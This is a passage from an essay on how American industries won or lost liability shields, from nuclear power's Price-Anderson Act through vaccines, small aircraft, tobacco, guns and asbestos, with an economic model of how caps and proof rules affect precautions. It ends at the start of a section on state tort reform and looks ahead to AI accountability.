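# How industries have shaped liability law, and what that predicts for AI accountability

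## How liability affects safety, and why industries organise to change it

Liability law determines who pays when a product, service or activity hurts someone. Most of it is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. An injured person sues, and a court can order whoever is responsible to pay compensation. This also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, since a company that expects to pay for them will spend money to have fewer. American industries have been asking legislatures to change these rules since at least 1957, when the nuclear power industry obtained a limit on what it could owe after an accident. Vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and internet platforms later asked for changes too, and AI companies have now joined the debate.

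### What an injured person has to prove

Most tort suits allege negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The claimant bears the burden of proof, so they must convince the court that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm that money can compensate. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Negligence* lists these four elements as duty, breach, causation and damages.

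An American case about a sunken barge shows how the elements fit together. In January 1944, a tug's crew let a row of barges break loose off a Manhattan pier. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke away. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. He reasoned that an owner is negligent when the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge breaks away (P) times the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the owner fails to take them. He held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

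How much the owner recovered then depended on what the attendant's absence had caused. Nobody would have listened to the attendant about the mooring lines, so his absence did not cause the collision, and the owner recovered that damage in full. But the attendant would have noticed the leak and called the tugs, which had pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

A careless defendant owes nothing if the carelessness did not cause the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, gives the example of a surgeon who operates negligently on a patient who would have died anyway. When the cause is uncertain, courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the likelihood that it caused the harm exceeds 50%. Under that rule, a factory that knows it causes 30% of the cancers in a district, and that nobody can tell which ones, will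 never pay for any of them. Courts could instead hold each firm liable in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. California's supreme court did something close to this in 1980 for the drug DES, but *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010) reports that most other state high courts have declined to extend the idea to asbestos, lead paint or tobacco.

Strict liability does not require a breach of duty, so the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

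Product liability, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, falls between negligence and strict liability. Its modern American form dates from a 1963 California decision and a 1965 restatement of tort law that codified the same idea. Lawyers often call it strict because a claim depends on the product's condition, not the seller's conduct. Goldberg and Zipursky think the label misleads, because the product must still be substandard in some way. It may have been made incorrectly (a manufacturing defect), its design may be worse than it should have been (a design defect), or it may lack a warning that would have made it reasonably safe (a warning defect). For design and warnings, much of the scholarship treats "defective" as little different from "careless". Judges made this law, which helps explain why companies unhappy with it have so often gone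 to legislatures.

### What a precaution is worth to the firm

In the standard economic model, a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm that pays for all the harm bears this entire cost, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society. The firm therefore takes a precaution if it costs less than the expected damages it saves.

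Suppose a firm's activity has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. If the firm must pay for all the harm, the precaution reduces its expected damages from $100 million to $50 million, so the firm takes it. If a legislature then caps the damages a court can award at $2 billion, the physical danger is unchanged, but the precaution saves the firm only $10 million, so the firm does without it. The firm also does without it if damages are uncapped but victims can prove their case only half the time, because the precaution then saves $25 million, which is still less than it costs.

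| Rule (strict liability) | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the firm spend $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Cap of $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Victims can prove half of cases | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | No |
| Complete liability shield | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

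A cap, a rule of evidence and a liability shield (a law that blocks suits altogether) all change the same number for a firm, the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. In this example, that product has to stay above $6 billion for the precaution to be worth buying. Two modest changes can therefore stop the firm from buying it when neither would alone. With a cap of $8 billion, the precaution saves the firm $40 million, and with a 70% chance of proof it saves $35 million, so the firm would still buy it in either case. With both, the precaution saves only $28 million, and the firm would not buy it. Anyone who judges a liability bill by its cap, without reading the sections on who must prove what, can easily get its effect wrong.

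Negligence gives a firm a stronger incentive to take precautions, and one that holds up under larger reductions in liability, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. If a court would treat the $30 million precaution as required, taking it removes the firm's whole $100 million exposure. If proof succeeds only half the time, a firm that does nothing still faces $50 million, so it takes the precaution. With the $2 billion cap it faces only $20 million, so it does not. Shavell makes the general point that damages under negligence can fall somewhat below the harm and still give firms enough reason to take care.

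Negligence also has weaknesses. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. And a court can require only the precautions it can observe and evaluate. It would be hard to establish how often a driver glanced at the rear-view mirror, to use Shavell's example, and a company's internal testing may be just as hard for an outsider to reconstruct.

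In the model, if injurers escape liability half the time, doubling the award restores their original incentive to take care. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages (awards above the harm done), so a limit on them matters most where harm is hard to trace.

All of this assumes that a firm calculates correctly and can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists some of the ways real firms depart from this ideal, including inability to pay for the harm they cause, hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence.

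### Who organises

The cap in the example saves the firm an expected $60 million. Under full liability, the firm expected to spend $80 million on the precaution and the remaining damages. Under the cap, it skips the precaution and expects to pay $20 million in damages. Potential victims, who had been fully covered, now face $100 million of expected harm and $20 million of expected compensation, a loss of $80 million. Their loss is larger than the firm's gain, but if there are 40 million of them, each is worse off by two dollars.

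The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with only two dollars each at stake so often fail to organise. Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped to obtain it, so each has a reason to let others do the work (the free-rider problem). In a large group nearly everybody reasons this way, but in a small group one member's share of the benefit may cover the whole cost of the campaign. According to the entry on collective action in the Dictionary of Economics, either small numbers or "selective incentives" (rewards that only contributors get) can be enough for a group to organise. Trade associations can have both. Future accident victims are even harder to organise because they do not yet know that they will be victims.

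George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry can offer politicians votes and resources, while a voter who stands to lose a trivial sum will not find it worthwhile even to learn about the bill. Stigler thought industries mainly seek four kinds of favour: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, controls on substitute products, and price-fixing. Liability limits are not on his list, though they are close to a subsidy that does not appear in a budget. He also recognised that industries can fail, because the people who would lose from a bill will "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation" when they can organise.

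Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. A retrospective in ProMarket, an economics publication, calls overclaiming the article's most notable weakness, and Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He tried to predict how early each state would license an occupation, based on the occupation's size and concentration in cities, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's claim, that a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms over small ones, as costly drug-approval requirements do.

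In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Olson's and Stigler's arguments to technology. He expects the largest companies to shape any statute written specially for AI, so he prefers to rely on general tort law. The concern about capture applies at least as strongly to a liability shield, since that is also a specially written statute.

Injury lawyers, like industry, are a small group with a lot at stake. In America they usually work for a share of the proceeds, typically 25% to 33% for an individual client, so a law that reduces awards directly reduces their income. Their national association, now the American Association for Justice, lobbies against limits, and the ABA Journal's *New Name, New Strategies* counted 14 trial lawyers among the winners of House seats at a single election. The Manhattan Institute's *Trial Lawyers, Inc*, a hostile account from a conservative think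 tank, describes them as an industry that spends heavily on politics to defend the legal changes that enriched it. The basic point seems right, even allowing for the hostility. The simple version of Olson's account leaves out that, although victims cannot organise, lawyers with an interest in their lawsuits can. But the lawyers' interests only partly match the victims'. A compensation fund that paid victims quickly and without lawyers might suit the victims well and the lawyers badly.

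### The case for limits

Limits on liability can be justified even when industries gain from them. The model implies that damages can be too high. If the invented firm had to pay $30 billion for a $10 billion harm, it would spend up to $150 million on a precaution worth $50 million, or abandon a worthwhile activity. Court errors can also lead to too much precaution. Shavell shows that a firm unsure how a court will judge its conduct tends to take more care than the law requires, to guard against a wrong verdict. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* adds a concern about new products, which may be safer overall than those they replace but carry unfamiliar risks. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, liability will discourage some improvements in safety.

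Lawsuits are also expensive. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collects estimates of how much victims receive from each dollar that defendants pay in tort cases, and several fall between 37 and 47 cents. At those rates, delivering a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses, and prices rise to cover them. In the paper's example, a widget costs $10 to make and does $1 of expected harm, so anyone who values it above $11 should buy it. Litigation costs of 40 cents each for the maker and the buyer bring the total to $11.80, so a customer who values the widget at $11.50 doesn't buy it.

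Polinsky and Shavell's most striking case is a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits drove its price up twentyfold, more than a million fewer preschool children received it, and the vaccine became no safer. Light aircraft have a similar history. Sales of new planes fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later. Manufacturers blamed liability costs, though they were lobbying for relief at the time. Two studies found that the growth in litigation had not made planes safer. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, because regulators and worried customers already push makers towards safety.

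Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this would abolish a whole field of law, including ordinary negligence, because nobody has produced a particular kind of statistical proof that it works. Few bodies of law, they argue, could pass that test. They find the analysis's trust in markets and regulators inexplicable. They also object that it leaves out the principle that a person wrongfully injured should be able to hold the injurer to account.

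Much of this dispute depends on the product. The statistical evidence covered light aircraft, cars and that one vaccine, all of which are regulated, and aircraft buyers have strong reason to study the risks. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen after an oil spill, since strangers have no purchases to withhold. Their argument gives little support to an industry that seeks protection from liability before it is regulated, or whose accidents would mostly harm people who never bought anything from it. How liability limits affected safety where legislatures adopted them is a separate, empirical question.

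### Telling influence from coincidence

A law that suits an industry may have passed for reasons other than the industry's influence. Legislators may have found the public arguments convincing, or a crisis may have forced them to act. Three comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

One way to judge whether an industry shaped a law is to compare what it asked for, in testimony, letters or draft bills, with the text that passed. A match on an odd detail, such as an unusual definition or an exact dollar figure, is stronger evidence than agreement on a general aim. The request also has to come before the text, and a bill that was already moving when the lobby arrived is weak evidence of the lobby's power. Another check is whether places where the lobby was weak passed the same law at the same time. If they did, the lobby probably did not make the difference.

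Stigler's study of state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s shows how an industry can influence rules, and how hard that influence is to prove. Railways wanted to hold back trucks, which competed with them mainly on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that difference. Across the country, states tended to allow heavier trucks where rail hauls were long, where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But legislators who only wanted to protect their highways would also tend to allow heavier trucks where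 the roads were good. Comparisons like these can make industry influence seem more or less likely, but they seldom prove it. They also need to include cases where lobbying failed, because looking only at successes exaggerates a lobby's power.

Five questions make the campaigns comparable, from nuclear power to AI:

1. What set it off? An accident, a court ruling and a jump in insurance prices put different pressures on a legislature.
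2. What did the industry ask for? This means the request on record before the bargaining, since the final law may be a retreat from it.
3. Who opposed it, and were they organised?
4. What did the public get in return? A compensation fund, compulsory insurance or a new regulator can replace some of what victims gave up, and some of the lost incentive too.
5. What happened afterwards, to safety, to the injured and to the industry's output? Promises made during a campaign are cheap, and this is where one can check them.

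## Industries that sought shields of their own, 1957 to 2006

Between 1957 and 2005 Congress passed liability protections for four industries: nuclear power, childhood vaccines, small aircraft and guns. Three bigger efforts failed. President Clinton vetoed a bill to shield manufacturers in general in 1996. Limits on suits against tobacco companies failed in the Senate in 1998, and a trust fund that would have ended most asbestos lawsuits fell two votes short in the Senate in 2006.

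### Nuclear power, 1957

The nuclear industry asked for a liability shield without an accident to prompt it. The government owned every American reactor until a 1954 law let private companies build them. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress at the hearings on that law that the damage from a major accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. He suggested that companies buy as much insurance as the market would sell and that the government provide the rest. By 1956 insurers had organised three pools that could together offer about $60 million for each plant. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, but the utilities said $60 million was too little for a catastrophe.

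It is unclear how much the industry needed the help. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said that the lack of insurance would not hold up its planned reactor. In January 1956 a panel advising Congress reported that a lack of insurance could not delay any substantial project for another two or three years. That March, just after the first bills on the subject had reached Congress, Consolidated Edison's president said that the company would build the reactor but leave out the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Congress wanted reactors quickly, and many Democrats feared that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead, so the industry never had to show that it would carry out its threat.

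The nuclear industry asked for complete cover above what private insurance would pay. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors, proposed that the federal government promise to pay without limit, which would also have protected victims. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who chaired the responsible committee, doubted that Congress would agree to an unlimited commitment. His staff director proposed $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Under the bill that became the Price-Anderson Act, the government would pay up to $500 million on top of the $60 million of insurance, and no one would be liable for damages beyond that total of $560 million. The industry got most of the protection it had requested, and the limit on what victims could collect was due in good part to Anderson's worry about the budget.

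The figure had little to do with the danger. The commission told the committee in 1956 that the worst accident at a 200-megawatt plant could cause $900 million in damage. The commission's 1957 study of a plant near a major city put the worst case at $7 billion, and power producers cited that study to support their own case, according to EBSCO's reference entry on the act.

Future victims had no organisation to represent them. The bill's main critic, Congressman Chet Holifield, warned that it would let companies take undue risks with other people's lives, and he wanted the government to build reactors at isolated sites. The bill stalled in 1956 because the parties were fighting over his rival plan, but it passed easily the next year. In return, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) gave the public compulsory insurance by making financial protection a condition of every reactor licence.

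In 1975, Congress amended the law to begin replacing the federal money with a pool funded by reactor owners, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the nuclear regulator by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). When the 80th large reactor got its licence in 1982, insurance and the pool together exceeded $560 million, and the federal government's promise to pay effectively ended for large reactors.

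| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per plant | $500 million per site |
| Pool of reactor owners | None | Up to $165.9 million for each of 95 reactors |
| Federal money | $500 million | None for large reactors |
| Limit on liability for one accident | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

If an accident costs more than the site's own policy covers, every owner of a large reactor pays an equal share of the excess, whoever caused it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount owners could owe would take more than six years. Congress would have to approve any payment beyond the policy and the owners' contributions, and the law does not specify a source for the money.

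The arrangement also helps victims in some ways. Owners must assume all liability to the public, and after a severe release they must waive most of their legal defences, so an injured neighbour would not need to work out which of several companies had been careless. But suppliers pay nothing, and Ralph Nader complained to Congress in 1975 that the law protected giants such as Westinghouse and General Electric along with small parts makers.

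For safety, the equal shares matter more than the total. The owner of a single reactor that caused a $16.3 billion accident would contribute about 1% of the compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average insurance premium for a site with one reactor at only about $1.1 million a year. Fear of losing the plant is probably a stronger deterrent. Arceneaux and colleagues report that cleaning up the reactor after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million. Insurers paid only $71 million over claims from the public, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses.

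No American accident has yet cost more than the site's own policy would pay, so the pool has never been used. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima disaster of 2011 did over $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public. The liability limit for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

Congress has renewed the law repeatedly, most recently in March 2024, when a spending act extended it by forty years to the end of 2065. *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024), by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, objects that neither chamber held a hearing. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have the 1957 limit of $560 million, unadjusted for inflation. NuScale has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. Although the plant would produce 462 megawatts, under current rules its owner would need at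 most $74 million of insurance for all six reactors and would stay out of the pool. The government would pay the rest, up to a total of $560 million.

### Childhood vaccines, 1986

Unlike the nuclear industry, vaccine makers could point to a crisis, which the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) for disabilities and developmental delays in their children. Plaintiffs filed only nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

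Some legal scholars doubted that lawsuits fully explained the departures. Whatever the cause, a country with one fragile supplier of a vaccine that nearly every child receives had good reason to act, and the threat to supply was more visible than the utilities' threat had been.

The politics were unusual because an organised group of claimants also wanted a new law. Dissatisfied Parents Together, a group formed by parents who believed that DTP had injured their children, found lawsuits slow and uncertain. Manufacturers wanted a compensation fund to replace lawsuits, while the parents wanted both the fund and the right to sue. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 was a compromise that requires an injured person to go to the fund first and allows them to sue afterwards on limited grounds.

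The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how the fund works. A claimant files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and one of eight special masters, who act much like judges, decides it. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the claimant's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove otherwise. This rebuttable presumption removes the hardest part of most vaccine cases. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove causation with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

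The fund pays successful claimants for medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. For a death, it pays $250,000, an amount Congress set in the 1986 law. It also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even in failed cases if the claimant brought them in good faith and on a reasonable basis. This addresses part of the earlier worry that a quick compensation fund would ruin the lawyers of the victims it helped.

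The 1986 act created the programme without a way to pay for it, and Congress added an excise tax the following year. The tax was originally higher for riskier vaccines, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for polio. Congress replaced those rates in 1997 with a flat one, now 75 cents a dose. A maker whose vaccine causes more injuries than a competitor's therefore pays the same rate, so the tax gives makers little incentive to design safer vaccines.

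Lawsuits no longer give vaccine makers a reason to adopt safer designs. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in April 1992, when she was six months old, and had more than a hundred in the next month. A special master rejected her parents' petition for compensation, so they sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have used a safer design. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars claims over side effects that "were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a six-justice majority, replied that a manufacturer can always avoid a vaccine's side effects by designing a different vaccine, so on the parents' reading the word "unavoidable" would mean nothing. The act therefore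 blocks every design claim and leaves only claims about manufacturing and warnings.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought that manufacturers should have to show in each case that a side effect was unavoidable. She warned of "a regulatory vacuum" in which, as The New York Times reported, nobody makes sure that manufacturers keep up with science. Scalia answered that federal agencies were now responsible for improving vaccine design and the fund for compensation, so the act had replaced both useful functions of a design lawsuit. Whether he was right depends on how well the agencies do their work, which can't be determined from the text of the statute.

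The market stabilised, and the fund has paid about $4.8 billion in awards, according to ProPublica. It made roughly one award for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2023. But the process has become slow, although Congress intended most decisions to take no more than 240 days. At the end of September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were waiting. The special masters had closed about 1,300 in the previous year, and at that rate the backlog would take about two and a half years to clear.

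Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has attacked the shield, saying that it protects drug companies "no matter how reckless" they are, as Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves* (2025) reports. An industry spokesman told ProPublica that the programme "doesn't shield manufacturers from liability", which is hard to reconcile with *Bruesewitz*. Without a new law, Kennedy can add injuries to the programme's injury table or remove them, subject to challenge in court. The law also ties the programme's coverage to the vaccines the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for routine use in children, as the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* explains, so disputes over that schedule can extend to liability.

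### Small aircraft, 1994

Small-aircraft sales slumped after 1978. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. The companies blamed what they called the long tail of liability. Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over a design its engineers had finished a generation earlier.

In the late 1980s, small-aircraft manufacturers supported bills that would have set national rules for fault in small-aircraft accidents. The injury lawyers' association opposed the bills, and they failed. The manufacturers then asked only for a time limit on suits. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars suits against the manufacturer over a plane more than 18 years old, if it has fewer than 20 passenger seats and was not flying a scheduled service. A new part starts its own 18-year period. The limit does not protect a manufacturer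 that misled the aviation regulator about a danger. It also does not apply to claims by people on the ground, claims by patients on emergency medical flights, or claims under a written warranty.

Those exceptions made the bill easier to defend. Most of the people who lost their right to sue were private pilots and their passengers, and the main pilots' association supported the bill because its members wanted new and cheaper planes. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 8. The bill set up no fund and did not make insurance compulsory. In return, the public got a promise from Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, that the company would start making piston planes again if Congress passed the law.

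Cessna kept the promise by building a factory in Independence, Kansas, and was delivering new planes by early 1997. The industry's sales rose from 928 aircraft in 1994 to about 2,800 in 2000. The recovery was real, but the economy was also booming, and sales were still less than a sixth of their 1978 peak.

The law probably did less to weaken incentives for safe new designs than a cap on damages would have. A manufacturer still faces full liability for a plane's first 18 years. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar of damages due 18 years from now costs the manufacturer less than 30 cents today, so the liability that Congress removed was never a large factor in design decisions. The law did more to weaken the incentive to warn owners about old planes or fix them. Economists later used the 18-year cutoff to study the law's effect on accidents.

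### The general product liability bill, 1996

Other manufacturers had wanted national limits on product liability since about 1980. Product liability is mostly state law, so a company that sells in fifty states can face fifty sets of rules. A jump in insurance prices in the mid-1980s strengthened their case. Bills came up in one Congress after another without passing. Then the Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a programme that included limits on lawsuits.

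The bill that reached President Clinton in 1996 would have covered almost every product. It limited punitive damages in most cases to $250,000 or twice the compensation, whichever was greater. It barred suits over durable goods more than 15 years old. It also made each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so if one of two responsible companies was bankrupt, the victim would lose that company's share. Nobody offered a fund or a new regulator in exchange. Supporters argued that the public would benefit from lower prices and more new products. Those benefits are hard to see, and nobody could promise them the way Cessna could promise a factory.

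The bill's breadth also gave many groups a reason to oppose it, including injury lawyers, consumer groups, and organisations of state legislators and judges. Their reasons ranged from legal fees to federalism. Clinton vetoed it on 2 May. One of his objections was that it overrode state law mainly where state law was more favourable to injured people, and left stricter state limits on liability in place. His critics blamed the veto on injury lawyers, who were important donors to his party. Both explanations could be true. A week later the House voted 258 to 163 to override the veto, 23 votes short of the two-thirds required.

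After the veto, business groups sought narrower protections. In 1998 Clinton signed a law protecting companies that supply raw materials for medical implants, a measure from the vetoed bill. In 1999 he signed the Y2K Act, which covered computer date failures.

### Tobacco, 1997 and 1998

Cigarette companies had defeated individual smokers in court for forty years, usually by arguing that the smoker knew the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. The old defence did not work well against the states because they had not chosen to smoke. Internal documents showing what the companies had known about nicotine made a trial look even riskier.

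In June 1997 the tobacco companies and the states' attorneys general announced a deal. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation of nicotine by the Food and Drug Administration, and give up much of their advertising. In exchange they wanted an end to class actions and to punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly cap on what they paid in other suits. Only Congress could grant these protections, because a deal with the states could not take away the rights of smokers who had not signed it.

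The offer was enormous, but public health leaders, including the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop, asked why Congress should give the companies any protection when it could regulate and tax them without their consent. Senator John McCain's bill raised the companies' payments to $516 billion and dropped most of the limits on suits. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on advertisements calling the bill a tax increase. In May the Senate removed the last limit, the yearly ceiling, after a test vote of 61 to 37. The bill died on 17 June, when its supporters won only 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

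The tobacco companies settled with the states anyway, agreeing in November 1998 to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. They had already settled with the other four. The settlements ended the states' claims but left smokers free to sue. In 2000 a Florida jury ordered the companies to pay a class of smokers about $145 billion in punitive damages. Florida's courts later threw out the award, but it shows the kind of verdict the companies had been trying to buy protection from.

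### Guns, 2005

The gun industry's campaign grew out of the same kind of lawsuit. New Orleans and Chicago sued gun companies in late 1998, and more than thirty other cities and counties brought similar cases. Some plaintiffs argued that guns lacked safety features that would stop a child from firing them. Others argued that manufacturers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to criminals, creating a public nuisance that cost the city money for police and hospitals. Courts dismissed many of the suits, but defending them was expensive, and in 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to change how it designed and sold guns. Gun owners boycotted the company in response.

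The gun industry asked Congress to end suits over crimes that other people commit with its products, including suits already in court. Its main ally was the National Rifle Association, which had about four million members. City governments, gun-control groups and injury lawyers opposed the bill. They nearly won in March 2004, when senators attached a renewal of the ban on assault weapons, the NRA withdrew its support, and the Senate voted the bill down 90 to 8. Republicans gained four Senate seats that November, and the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act passed the next year without the renewal.

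The act still allows several kinds of suit. A person can sue over a defective gun, though generally not if someone fired it in committing a crime. A dealer can be liable for selling to a buyer it should have known was dangerous, and people can sue for breach of contract. The exception that has mattered most covers a company that knowingly violated a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation led to the harm. In return for the industry's protection, the act required dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with each handgun, but it created no compensation fund.

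The marketing exception led to the industry's best-known payment. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, families of nine victims sued Remington, which had made the rifle. They argued that its advertising promoted the weapon for combat-style use, violating Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. Connecticut's supreme court let this claim proceed in 2019. Remington went bankrupt, and in February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The settlement does not bind any court in other cases, but it showed that victims' families could obtain compensation despite the shield.

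Mexico tried to use the same exception. It sued American manufacturers in 2021, arguing that they helped dealers they knew were supplying drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had mostly described the manufacturers' failure to stop sales by others, which is not enough to make a company an accomplice, and had not plausibly described them assisting particular illegal sales. The exception is still available to plaintiffs who can point to a statutory violation. Since 2021, New York and several other states have passed statutes on gun marketing and distribution, partly to give plaintiffs a basis for using it.

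### Asbestos, 2006

Companies used the mineral asbestos as insulation for decades. It causes cancers and lung disease that may appear forty years after a worker breathed it in. By the early 2000s more than 700,000 people had filed claims, and dozens of companies had gone bankrupt. The courts wanted relief as much as the defendants did. In 1997 and 1999 the Supreme Court rejected attempts to settle the claims in bulk, and justices asked Congress to step in.

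Senators Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy proposed a trust fund of $140 billion, with companies paying $90 billion, insurers $46 billion and existing trusts the rest. A person with mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, would receive up to $1.1 million without proving who was at fault. Almost all asbestos suits would end. The plan broadly resembled the vaccine bargain on a far larger scale, and it offered better prospects to many victims of bankrupt companies.

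Disputes over who would pay and whether the money would last defeated the Senate bill to create an asbestos compensation fund. Large manufacturers with heavy liabilities supported it. Other companies, and many insurers, lobbied against it, although it was meant to help them, because they calculated that their fixed contributions would exceed their expected losses in court. Injury lawyers and much of organised labour also opposed it. Some Republicans feared that the fund would run out and leave taxpayers with the bill. They raised a budget objection, and on 14 February 2006 supporters got 58 of the 60 votes they needed to set it aside. One supporter was absent, and the majority leader had switched his own vote to no so that he could bring the bill back later. He never did, and asbestos claimants still rely on lawsuits and on the trusts that bankrupt companies leave behind.

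### Why some campaigns won and others lost

| Campaign | Provision for the injured | Federal control of the product's design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Compulsory insurance and federal money | Yes | Passed |
| Vaccines, 1986 | No-fault fund | Yes | Passed |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | None | Yes | Passed |
| Products in general, 1996 | None | Some products only | Vetoed |
| Tobacco, 1998 | Payments to the states and limited suits | Offered in the deal | Failed in the Senate |
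| Guns, 2005 | None | Almost none | Passed |
| Asbestos, 2006 | $140 billion fund | Largely out of use | Failed in the Senate |

Generosity does not explain which industries won. The two largest offers of money failed, while aircraft and gun companies offered the injured nothing and succeeded. Tobacco and asbestos companies had to offer so much because hundreds of thousands of people were already ill, many with lawyers and cases under way, so their failure does not show that offering a fund hurts. When Congress protected nuclear power, there were no victims to object. This fits Olson's account of who organises, with the refinement that injuries create opposition only after they have happened.

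Threatening to stop supplying something the public wanted seems to have greatly helped industries win liability shields. Utilities said they would not run reactors without protection, two vaccine makers had left the market, and Cessna had closed its production lines. Tobacco companies could not use this threat, because many of their opponents would have welcomed an end to cigarette sales. Asbestos companies had mostly stopped selling asbestos. The gun industry did warn that lawsuits could bankrupt it, but I doubt that this would have been enough without the votes of gun owners.

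Narrow requests also did better than broad ones, at least when the industry stayed united. The aircraft makers won after cutting their request to one provision. The asbestos bill covered a single product, but it divided companies, and Congress can easily justify doing nothing when it hears from businesses on both sides.

None of these patterns deserves much confidence, because there are only seven cases and the losing bills came close to becoming law. The 1996 bill had majorities in both chambers, and the asbestos bill had a majority in the Senate. With a different president in 1996 and two more votes in 2006, the successes would include the broadest request and one of the most bitterly divided industries.

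The cases differ most in what still encouraged safety after lawsuits were limited. Federal agencies approve the designs of reactors, vaccines and aircraft before anyone can sell or operate them. In the 1970s Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns, so the 2005 act limited lawsuits against an industry whose designs no federal safety agency reviewed. By contrast, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes in 2009, tobacco companies got no limit on lawsuits in exchange.

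## The campaign to change state tort law, 1975 to 2026

The general product liability bill failed in Washington, but most tort law is state law, and business groups had far more success in the states. Doctors had already won changes to tort law in California.

### California's cap, 1975

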